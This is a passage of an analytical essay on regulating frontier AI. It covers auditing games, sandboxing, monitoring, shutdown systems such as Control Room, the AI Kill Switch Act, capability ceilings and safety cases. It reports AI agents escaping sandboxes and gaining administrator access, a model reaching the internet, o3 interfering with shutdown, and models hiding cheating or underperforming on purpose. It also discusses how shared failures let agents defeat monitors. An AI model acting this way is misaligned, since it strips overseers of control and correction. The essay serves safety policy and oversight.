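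The percentage of a model that has been explained would be a poor measure of how well it is understood. If 99.9% of a trillion-parameter model were explained, the rest would still contain a billion parameters, easily enough to hold a dangerous tendency. Researchers also disagree about what counts as explaining a part. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct 90% of an activation while the missing 10% contains the information that matters.

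In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues suggested a more rigorous way to judge an explanation, by how short a proof of the model's accuracy it makes possible. They studied tiny models trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Without any understanding of a model, they could prove its accuracy only by checking every input. The better they understood its mechanism, the shorter a proof they could write, although the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Nobody has come close to applying this method to a frontier model.

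A better test would ask the developer to predict, using evidence from inside the model, how the model would behave in conditions the developer has not tried. An examiner could choose the conditions, such as new tools or a message board shared by several agents. Once the developer had made its predictions, the examiner would run the model and check them. To earn credit for understanding, the developer should predict more accurately than a forecaster who had seen only the model's past behaviour.

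The examiner could add an exercise like the 2025 auditing game, planting hidden objectives in some copies of the model, leaving others unchanged, and asking the developer's auditors to tell which were which. If they found all of 30 independently planted objectives, the rule of three would put their miss rate below 10% for objectives of that kind. The unchanged copies would show how often they raise false alarms. For the results to be valid, the examiner would have to change the objectives every time, withhold the training data, and forbid the developer from training the model against the auditors' tools. Such training could teach the model to hide its objective from those tools, as OpenAI's model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

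Passing would still be limited evidence, because a planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed on its own. I would require the examination now and publish the scores, but I wouldn't yet make release depend on them. Nobody knows how today's developers would score, or whether those who score well have fewer problems after release. If a few years of results show that they do, a regulator could set a pass mark, with a higher one for models that could do more harm.

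## Limits on what a system can do, and the means to stop it

A developer that cannot foresee what its model will do can still limit the damage. If a company gives an agent a payment card with a $200 limit, the agent can lose at most $200 through that card, whether it misreads a price, falls for a fraud or buys something nobody asked for. The bank enforces the limit, so it holds even when the agent ignores its instructions. Telling the agent to spend no more than $200 doesn't guarantee this, because someone would have to predict whether it will obey.

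A duty to constrain would require developers to set limits that work like the bank's and to show that those limits hold. The limits can cover what a model can access, who may use it, how capable a developer may make it, and whether it may keep running.

### Limits on access

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. In July, its agents escaped from sandboxes that also had no direct internet connection, by going through an internal service that did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network boundaries that cut off the entire cluster. The company also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

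Isolation makes a model less useful, so developers relax it as the model moves out of research. ITHome reports that once OpenAI's staff start using a model for practical work, they may connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. The company therefore depends most on the model's good behaviour when the model can do the most damage, although evidence of good behaviour is still weak.

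A law could require that each agent have access only to the files, accounts and network addresses its task needs, and lose that access when the task ends. An agent repairing one program could then damage that program but not the payroll. An inspector can check a list of permissions much more easily than a claim about a model's tendencies.

### Limits on release

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few users or holding back some functions. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it judged to have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full capabilities only to a small group of testers. Limiting access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, and OpenAI can close the account of a tester who misuses it. The refusals protect less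 well than the restricted accounts because they depend on the model and its filters detecting every dangerous request.

Staged release does not address harm during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, partly addresses it. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical", regardless of the company's plans for the model. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the safeguards their internal advisory group recommends. A statute could keep the two levels and remove that discretion.

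### Defence in depth

Any single limit can fail, so nuclear engineers use several, an approach they call defence in depth. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of a reactor's radioactive material, sealed metal tubes surround the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel. Separate systems shut the reactor down and cool it, and emergency planners prepare to evacuate people nearby if everything else fails.

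Suppose a plant has three layers of protection and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together once in a million times (100 × 100 × 100). Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single cause defeats all three layers at once. These happen once in 1,000 times (a tenth of one in 100). Coincidental failures of all three layers add less than one in a million, so the total is still about one in 1,000, roughly a thousand times the rate if all failures were independent.

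Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about one in 1,000. If shared causes accounted for a hundredth of failures instead of a tenth, the figure would improve to about one in 10,000. Engineers who want a safer plant therefore often do better to diversify its layers than to add more.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started powering the cooling pumps. The pumps were needed because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of the reactor's full output.

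Some 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck a plant that its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about six metres. The water flooded most of the generators, much of the switchgear that distributed their power, and many of the backup batteries. A few generators stayed dry, but they were useless with their switchgear in a flooded basement, and three reactor cores melted.

Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and it kept two other reactors safe. It stood on slightly higher ground and was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Nearly all of TEPCO's backups depended on the same ground staying dry. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but the company did not raise its defences before the tsunami came.

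### What AI safeguards have in common

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company, thinks AI companies have much less redundancy than nuclear plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Even where AI companies have several layers of protection, those layers may share more causes of failure than a plant's do.

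Developers often use one model to monitor another. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI does this whenever it trains a frontier model. If both models learned from similar data, they may fail in similar ways, and a text that misleads one may mislead the other. A monitor from another company would probably share fewer of these failures. A simple program that blocks every network address not on a short list would share almost none, because it doesn't interpret text.

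Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same machines. In July OpenAI's agents used one shared service as a meeting place and a way out, and some of them later gained administrator access to a research cluster. If the monitoring software and its records had been on that cluster, the agents might have been able to disable them too. The company itself is another common cause of failure, since the same managers set the release date, staff the alert desk and decide how much testing is enough.

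Unlike a natural hazard such as a tsunami, a capable agent can search every layer of protection for a weak point. A more capable model may therefore make all the layers less reliable at once, and failure rates that testers measured with an older model may not apply to it.

Developers should have to test their safeguards together, because the attempts that defeat one may also be more likely to defeat another. Suppose testers stage 10,000 escape attempts, the sandbox fails to stop 100 of them, and the monitor misses 1% of all attempts. If the two safeguards failed independently, about one attempt would get past both. But if the attempts that are hard to block are also hard to notice, the monitor might miss ten of the 100, making the combined failure rate one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. Separate reports on the sandbox and the monitor would not reveal this.

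### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors.

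Under the second 30-minute rule, activity stops when the evidence is unclear, which applies the burden of proof to daily operations. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents and let the evaluation continue.

On 20 September a model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. OpenAI says that its monitor caught this and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI had again failed to isolate a model, though its detection had improved since July if this account is right.

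In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an identification number, and the servers that run the models check with Control Room whether that job still has permission to continue. When a researcher or a monitoring system cancels the permission, the servers stop producing output within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets permission.

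Putting the switch in the servers is a good design, because it doesn't rely on the agent or the researcher's own program to obey an order to stop. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes interfered with a shutdown program in tests, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

The 35 seconds is the shortest part of the delay, however. If OpenAI took the full 30 minutes to send an alert and another 30 to assess it, an agent could keep working for about an hour, or about 360 steps at one step every ten seconds. The hour begins only when a monitor detects something. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the surrounding research program may keep running after the model stops, so code that an agent has already started may need a separate switch. OpenAI has not published independent test results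 or the number of jobs that Control Room has stopped.

A shutdown duty should therefore set a maximum time between a system's first forbidden action and its last. Inspectors could check compliance with unannounced drills, in which testers plant forbidden but harmless behaviour in a job and time how long the company takes to stop it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The draft text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill ten days later. Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

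The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

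The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these means after finding that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The death threshold is about a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's, and the damage threshold is a tenth. The government could also act on warning signs, such as sabotage or concealment, before anyone had died. Orders would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry them out because the government could not shut a system down itself.

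Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, which is hard to reconcile with the drafting date. It also quotes better objections from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a break-in, expects officials to misuse the power, and thinks companies would do only the minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Officials would be slow, so the main benefit of the bill is that companies would have to build the switch and could use it themselves. Regular drills would make the safety baseline more reliable. The risk of misuse is a good reason to give companies a quick appeal to a court.

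The penalties may be too small to deter the largest companies. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. If it earned $50 billion a year from its models, or about $137 million a day, the maximum daily fine would equal about three and a half hours' revenue.

The bill would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered that model to outside users. The bill also can do little about models whose developers publish their parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without authorization from the developer's servers. The same is true of stolen copies. Limits on these models have to be imposed before publication or theft, so the law would have to regulate the decision to publish and require strong protection for parameters that remain secret.

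Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. At Fukushima the reactors shut down within seconds, but the fuel kept producing heat, which melted the cores over the following hours and days. An agent may have copied private data, changed records or installed programs on other people's computers before anyone stops it. TechCrunch, as cited by InfoCom, reports that one OpenAI agent's use of a public chatbot led to a leak of users' images, which could not be recovered by shutting down the agent. Developers should therefore have to keep records of what each agent changed, and have a plan for reversing those changes and warning the people affected.

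### Ceilings on capability

A ceiling on capability would forbid developers to build a dangerous system, whereas access limits and shutdown apply once the system exists. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes an American regulator that could prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and the licence would include a shutdown plan. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second would also need a licence.

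That second threshold is low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can in theory reach 10^17 operations a second, and a data centre running at that speed would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The rule would therefore cover many universities and small companies that could not train a frontier model on their own machines in any useful time.

The ban on using AI to improve other AI systems would outlaw normal practice, since OpenAI says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Amodei's proposed waiting period is narrower, because it would be temporary and exempt safety work. The ban on exceeding human intelligence raises a harder problem, because a regulator could not enforce it without a way to measure general intelligence, and a model can outperform mathematicians at proofs yet be worse than an office assistant at arranging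 a meeting.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

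The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for that measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the average penalty that developers minimise in pretraining. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a collection of its own code. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

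| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (future) | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He thinks this is urgent because, as soon as 2027, AI could improve pretraining too quickly for safety research to keep up.

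In his essay, he concedes that the measure has several weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, and as models approach it, a tiny change in the score could mean a large gain in ability.

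The omission of later training is the most serious of these. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time the company's models learned to reason at length and work as agents. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. It would also give developers a reason to stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of their computation on reinforcement learning. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several triggers, each enough to require a review.

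Enforcement is even less settled. Reuters, cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he named no first limit or date. Outsiders cannot check the published scores, because only OpenAI has the code it used to measure them. Amodei wants a qualified government agency to set capability thresholds, which would settle who decides, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not suggest any values.

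### Who can afford to wait

In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety* already described companies setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Companies have begun to pause, but under conditions they set themselves.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

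Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody can confirm how long the delay is, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's trial 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is even harder to check, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

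A developer that pauses can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A law could impose the same wait on every American developer, but not on foreign ones. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A ceiling that held for a year could use up all of it unless China accepted the same limit.

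Competition is a much weaker objection to limits on access and to shutdown duties. OpenAI's monitoring adds a fifth to the cost of running the models it covers, and narrow permissions and shutdown drills should cost a large developer far less than waiting a year would. Congress could impose these limits and duties without waiting for a treaty or an agreed way to measure intelligence.

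## Safety cases: the written argument that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is meant to settle whether the risk is acceptable, which a developer may still not know even with clean test results, working monitors, a strong sandbox and a fast way to stop its model.

An engineer writing a safety case for a bridge might start with the claim that it can safely carry 40-tonne lorries. In her argument, she breaks this claim into smaller ones, such as that the steel is strong enough and the foundations won't sink, and explains why the main claim follows from them. Load tests and soil samples are her evidence. She also states her assumptions, such as that no lorry will weigh more than 40 tonnes, and lists possible problems that would invalidate the argument, such as hidden rust.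 If 50-tonne lorries later start using the bridge, anyone who has read the safety case can tell that the argument no longer holds.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil companies had to adopt them after the worst accident in the industry's history.

### Piper Alpha

An explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 men on 6 July 1988. Maintenance workers had removed a pump's safety valve that day and covered the opening with a metal plate that wasn't tight enough to hold pressure. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump when another one broke down. Fuel leaked out and exploded, and the fire later burst the large gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual to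 keep them from sucking in divers, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls to start them.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the operator, Occidental, had a written permit system that should have warned the night shift about the valve, but staff often did not follow it. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the accident, and Cullen thought their inspection was too superficial to be much use in testing safety. In his 1990 report he recommended that every operator write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator.

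The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required operators to write a safety case that identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, showed that they had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and showed that their management systems were adequate. Operators needed the Health and Safety Executive to accept the case, and those with existing platforms had to get that acceptance by November 1995 or stop operating them.

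With a checklist, the regulator decides which precautions matter, and the operator complies by taking them. An inspector with a checklist could have confirmed that Piper Alpha had fire pumps, but a safety case would have required Occidental to explain how the pumps would start after an explosion had cut the crew off from the controls. With a safety case, the operator has to look for the dangers itself, which makes sense where it knows the installation better than any official. But a checklist is easier to enforce, and for a well-understood danger it may work just as well.

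Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since. This is only modest evidence that safety cases work, because the government also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different agency, and companies had to fit emergency valves to their pipelines.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Nobody could test that sentence as it stands, so the developer first has to define its terms. A novice is someone with no laboratory training. Help is serious if it raises novices' success rate at a harmless stand-in laboratory task by more than five percentage points, compared with using a search engine. The claim covers the public version of the model for the next six months. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

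To support the claim, the developer can argue either that the model lacks the ability to help or that its safeguards stop novices from getting the help. Each argument needs its own evidence.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Expert questions; a trial with volunteers | The model did its best, and the stand-in task is a fair substitute | Extra training brings out knowledge that the tests missed |
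| A filter blocks dangerous requests | Staged attacks by hired testers | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers | Somebody publishes a wording that gets past the filter |
| Blocked users cannot simply return | Identity checks; records of closed accounts | One person has one account | Criminals sell verified accounts |
| Nobody can run the model without the filter | A security audit | The parameters stay secret | Somebody steals them |

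The first row rests on tests. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt the stand-in task with the model and 100 with only a search engine. Eight succeed with the model and five without it. The model seems to have added three percentage points to the success rate, which is below the five-point limit. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +10 points, so the trial can't rule out serious help. At the same success rates, the developer would need about 1,200 volunteers in each group to bring the top of the interval below five points.

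The other three rows depend on safeguards. Suppose the filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests and its mistakes are independent. A user who sends 20 different dangerous requests has about a one in three chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 6%. The chance rises again if the user can open another account, so the identity checks matter about as much as the filter.

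The weakest assumption is that the model performed as well as it could in the tests, because OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch even GPT-6 Astra, its own model, underperforming on purpose. If the assumption is false, the claim depends only on the safeguards, which the developer may have built for a model it believed to be harmless. The developer should therefore design the safeguards as though the first row were wrong.

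The developer has also learned from writing the case that it should next recruit more volunteers, and that it should spend money on identity checks before improving a filter that already blocks 98% of requests. Neither step was obvious from a report that the model had "passed its biosecurity evaluations".

### The main kinds of argument

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. In an inability argument, such as the one in the first row of the table, developers claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its users tried. In a control argument, they claim that outside measures would prevent a catastrophe. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that the system would behave well even though it could do great harm. In a deference argument, they rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust.

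Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their models improved, and this has begun for hacking. OpenAI cannot make an inability argument about a model it has judged to have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so it has to rely on control and trustworthiness arguments. Agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes in July, which weakened control arguments. Trustworthiness arguments need evidence about how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, which is hard to get. Deference arguments still require somebody to make a case for trusting the adviser first.

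In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues examined how companies and governments could use safety cases. They concluded that developers could already write rudimentary ones from their existing safety policies, but would probably need research breakthroughs to write adequate ones for future systems. They saw flexibility as one of the main benefits. A statute that requires a particular test may be out of date within a year, whereas a developer can use the best evidence available in a safety case.

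The idea spread quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Its researchers drafted templates for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and that a developer can control a model that might be working against it.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, long a centre for research on safety cases. They object that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Clymer and Buhl both justify safety cases partly by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI unless AI developers adopt the techniques those industries use.

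Their main complaint is that AI researchers usually write a safety case too late, for a finished model that a company wants to release. The researchers then argue that the model is safe because tests have not found anything wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but their argument that an engine is safe also relies on the decisions they made about it from the first drawings onwards. In aviation, a safety case starts at the beginning of development and stays in use until the product is scrapped.

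Feakins and colleagues also criticise a template for a cyberattack argument that puts evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of new attacks, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Providing that explanation is the purpose of a safety case. They also object to a suggestion by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak systems. They think the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it matters whether a careful organisation built it.

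Instead, they propose the usual steps of safety engineering. The developer lists the events that could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It removes the dangers it can, reduces the others, and logs the risk that remains. A named person, the "risk owner", decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. The written argument then covers each danger through development, release and later use.

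One short example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these from its pretraining text, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model on human preferences to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it acts. Training on human preferences can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, a side effect the risk owner might accept.

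The Hugging Face incident supports their complaint about timing, because a safety case begun only when someone proposed a release would never have covered OpenAI's research model.

Their alternative is less convincing as a source of confidence. An engineer can show with data that a thicker blade will survive a heavier bird, but AI developers rarely know which training decisions make a model safer. A full record of careful decisions may therefore show only that they tried. Feakins and colleagues also cite the drop in scheming after deliberative alignment as an example of reducing a risk, although the models' awareness of being tested may explain part of the drop. A well-organised safety case could still be wrong if it relied on this result without recording that doubt.

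They also acknowledge that AI developers have no equivalent of the international standard that carmakers can turn into specific requirements for each part of a car. Each company therefore chooses its own list of dangers. Clymer and colleagues counted only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues point out that it is odd to count a flaw as a danger only once it is likely to do that much harm. A regulator that reviews safety cases should decide which harms they have to cover.

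### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models to gather what it called "more evidence of alignment", Help Net Security reported. The company made this a general policy on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

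The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave well, how they contain it, and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the details. For training, developers should use agents and human reviewers to find tasks that reward cheating, track how often the model recognises a test, and set thresholds that block the run if crossed. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its plans. For containment, developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, including caches of web pages. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

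Several of these rules address specific failures in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had used a shared internal service to reach the internet, and on 27 June on-call staff traced an alert to the agents but let the tests continue. Under the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. That rule would not have been enough on 27 June, because staff did respond to the alert but made the wrong decision.

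The guidelines also cover who decides whether a training run goes ahead. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a "dissent report" on any holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

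Three vetoes are better than one, but how much better depends on how independently the three people think. If each has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they work separately, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will spot it. If all three rely on the same document and briefing, that chance could be close to 50%. They also work for the same company and know what a cancelled run would cost it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff.

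OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. A nuclear engineer can reuse most of the last reactor's safety case because the new reactor works in much the same way. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, so its developer has to check whether each old argument still applies.

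thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but that they would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of dangers, since the list may leave out the one that matters. He also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model tries to break a limit, even if a safeguard stops it. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

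The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so internal use and public release would need a separate argument. On 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to the public. Outside assessors have started checking some of the evidence, under terms they agreed with OpenAI.

### Confirmation bias

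Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied accidents for decades, made the best-known objection to safety cases in a 2011 paper. She wrote that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to design it to remove the hazards they find. She also complained that supporters had little evidence that safety cases worked better than other methods.

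Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a similar objection to safety cases for AI. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case, done properly, is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of a safety case done properly, but Leveson and Greenblatt worry about what people do when their employer wants a particular answer.

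OpenAI's dissent report is a more practical reply because it assigns someone to find faults. A regulator could also measure how well the reviewers find them. An examiner would insert ten known errors into a draft, such as a misquoted test result or an assumption that contradicts the evidence, and count how many the reviewers found. If they found only four, the company would have good reason to distrust the safety cases those reviewers had already approved.

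### The paper exercise

In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

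Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it handed the work over, without making this clear to its customer. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the danger and prevented the deaths.

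This is a stronger objection than Leveson's, because the safety case itself did harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have looked at the duct. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily produce a similar document, especially since language models can quickly write hundreds of plausible pages.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and readable, written by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage complacency, but the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the name. Clymer and colleagues later used "risk case" for a second document, in which critics argue that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues criticise this use of the term, but the idea is close to OpenAI's dissent report and seems worth keeping under any name.

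To check whether a safety case is just a formality, an inspector can ask what the developer changed because of it and how many dangers remain unresolved. She can also ask an engineer who didn't write it to explain the main argument without notes. If the developer changed nothing and its engineers haven't read the safety case, it is probably worthless.

However, no inspection can make a company care about the answer. After resigning, David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports, wrote that people need to look deeper than rules or new laws and talk about culture (quoted in thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Occidental's permit system and the Nimrod safety case both support his view. A law can still help the employees who do care, because their managers then need a document that these employees can refuse to sign.

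### How confident should a reader be?

A regulator reading a safety case will want to know how likely its conclusion is to be right. The obvious method is to put a probability on each smaller claim and combine them. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true, and its writers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 60% sure of the whole. People who read ten convincing claims in a row tend to be much more confident than that.

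The same arithmetic can make a case look stronger than it is if its arguments share a cause of failure. In the bioweapon example, multiplying a 20% chance that the model has the ability after all by a 10% chance that the safeguards fail gives a 2% chance that both arguments are wrong. But a more capable model might know more biology and also be better at helping users word requests that get past the filter. If there is a 5% chance of one change that defeats both arguments, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%.

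Safety researchers have proposed many more sophisticated methods. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a range of them and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They found little evidence that any could be trusted in practice, because the inventors had mostly shown only that each method gave a sensible answer in one example.

A single confidence figure for a frontier model would therefore be of little use to a regulator at present. The regulator can instead ask which mistake would most easily overturn the case, what evidence the developer has that it hasn't made that mistake, and what would happen if the developer were wrong. In the example, those questions lead directly to the possibility that the model was hiding its ability, which a figure of 98% would have obscured.

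### When the system changes

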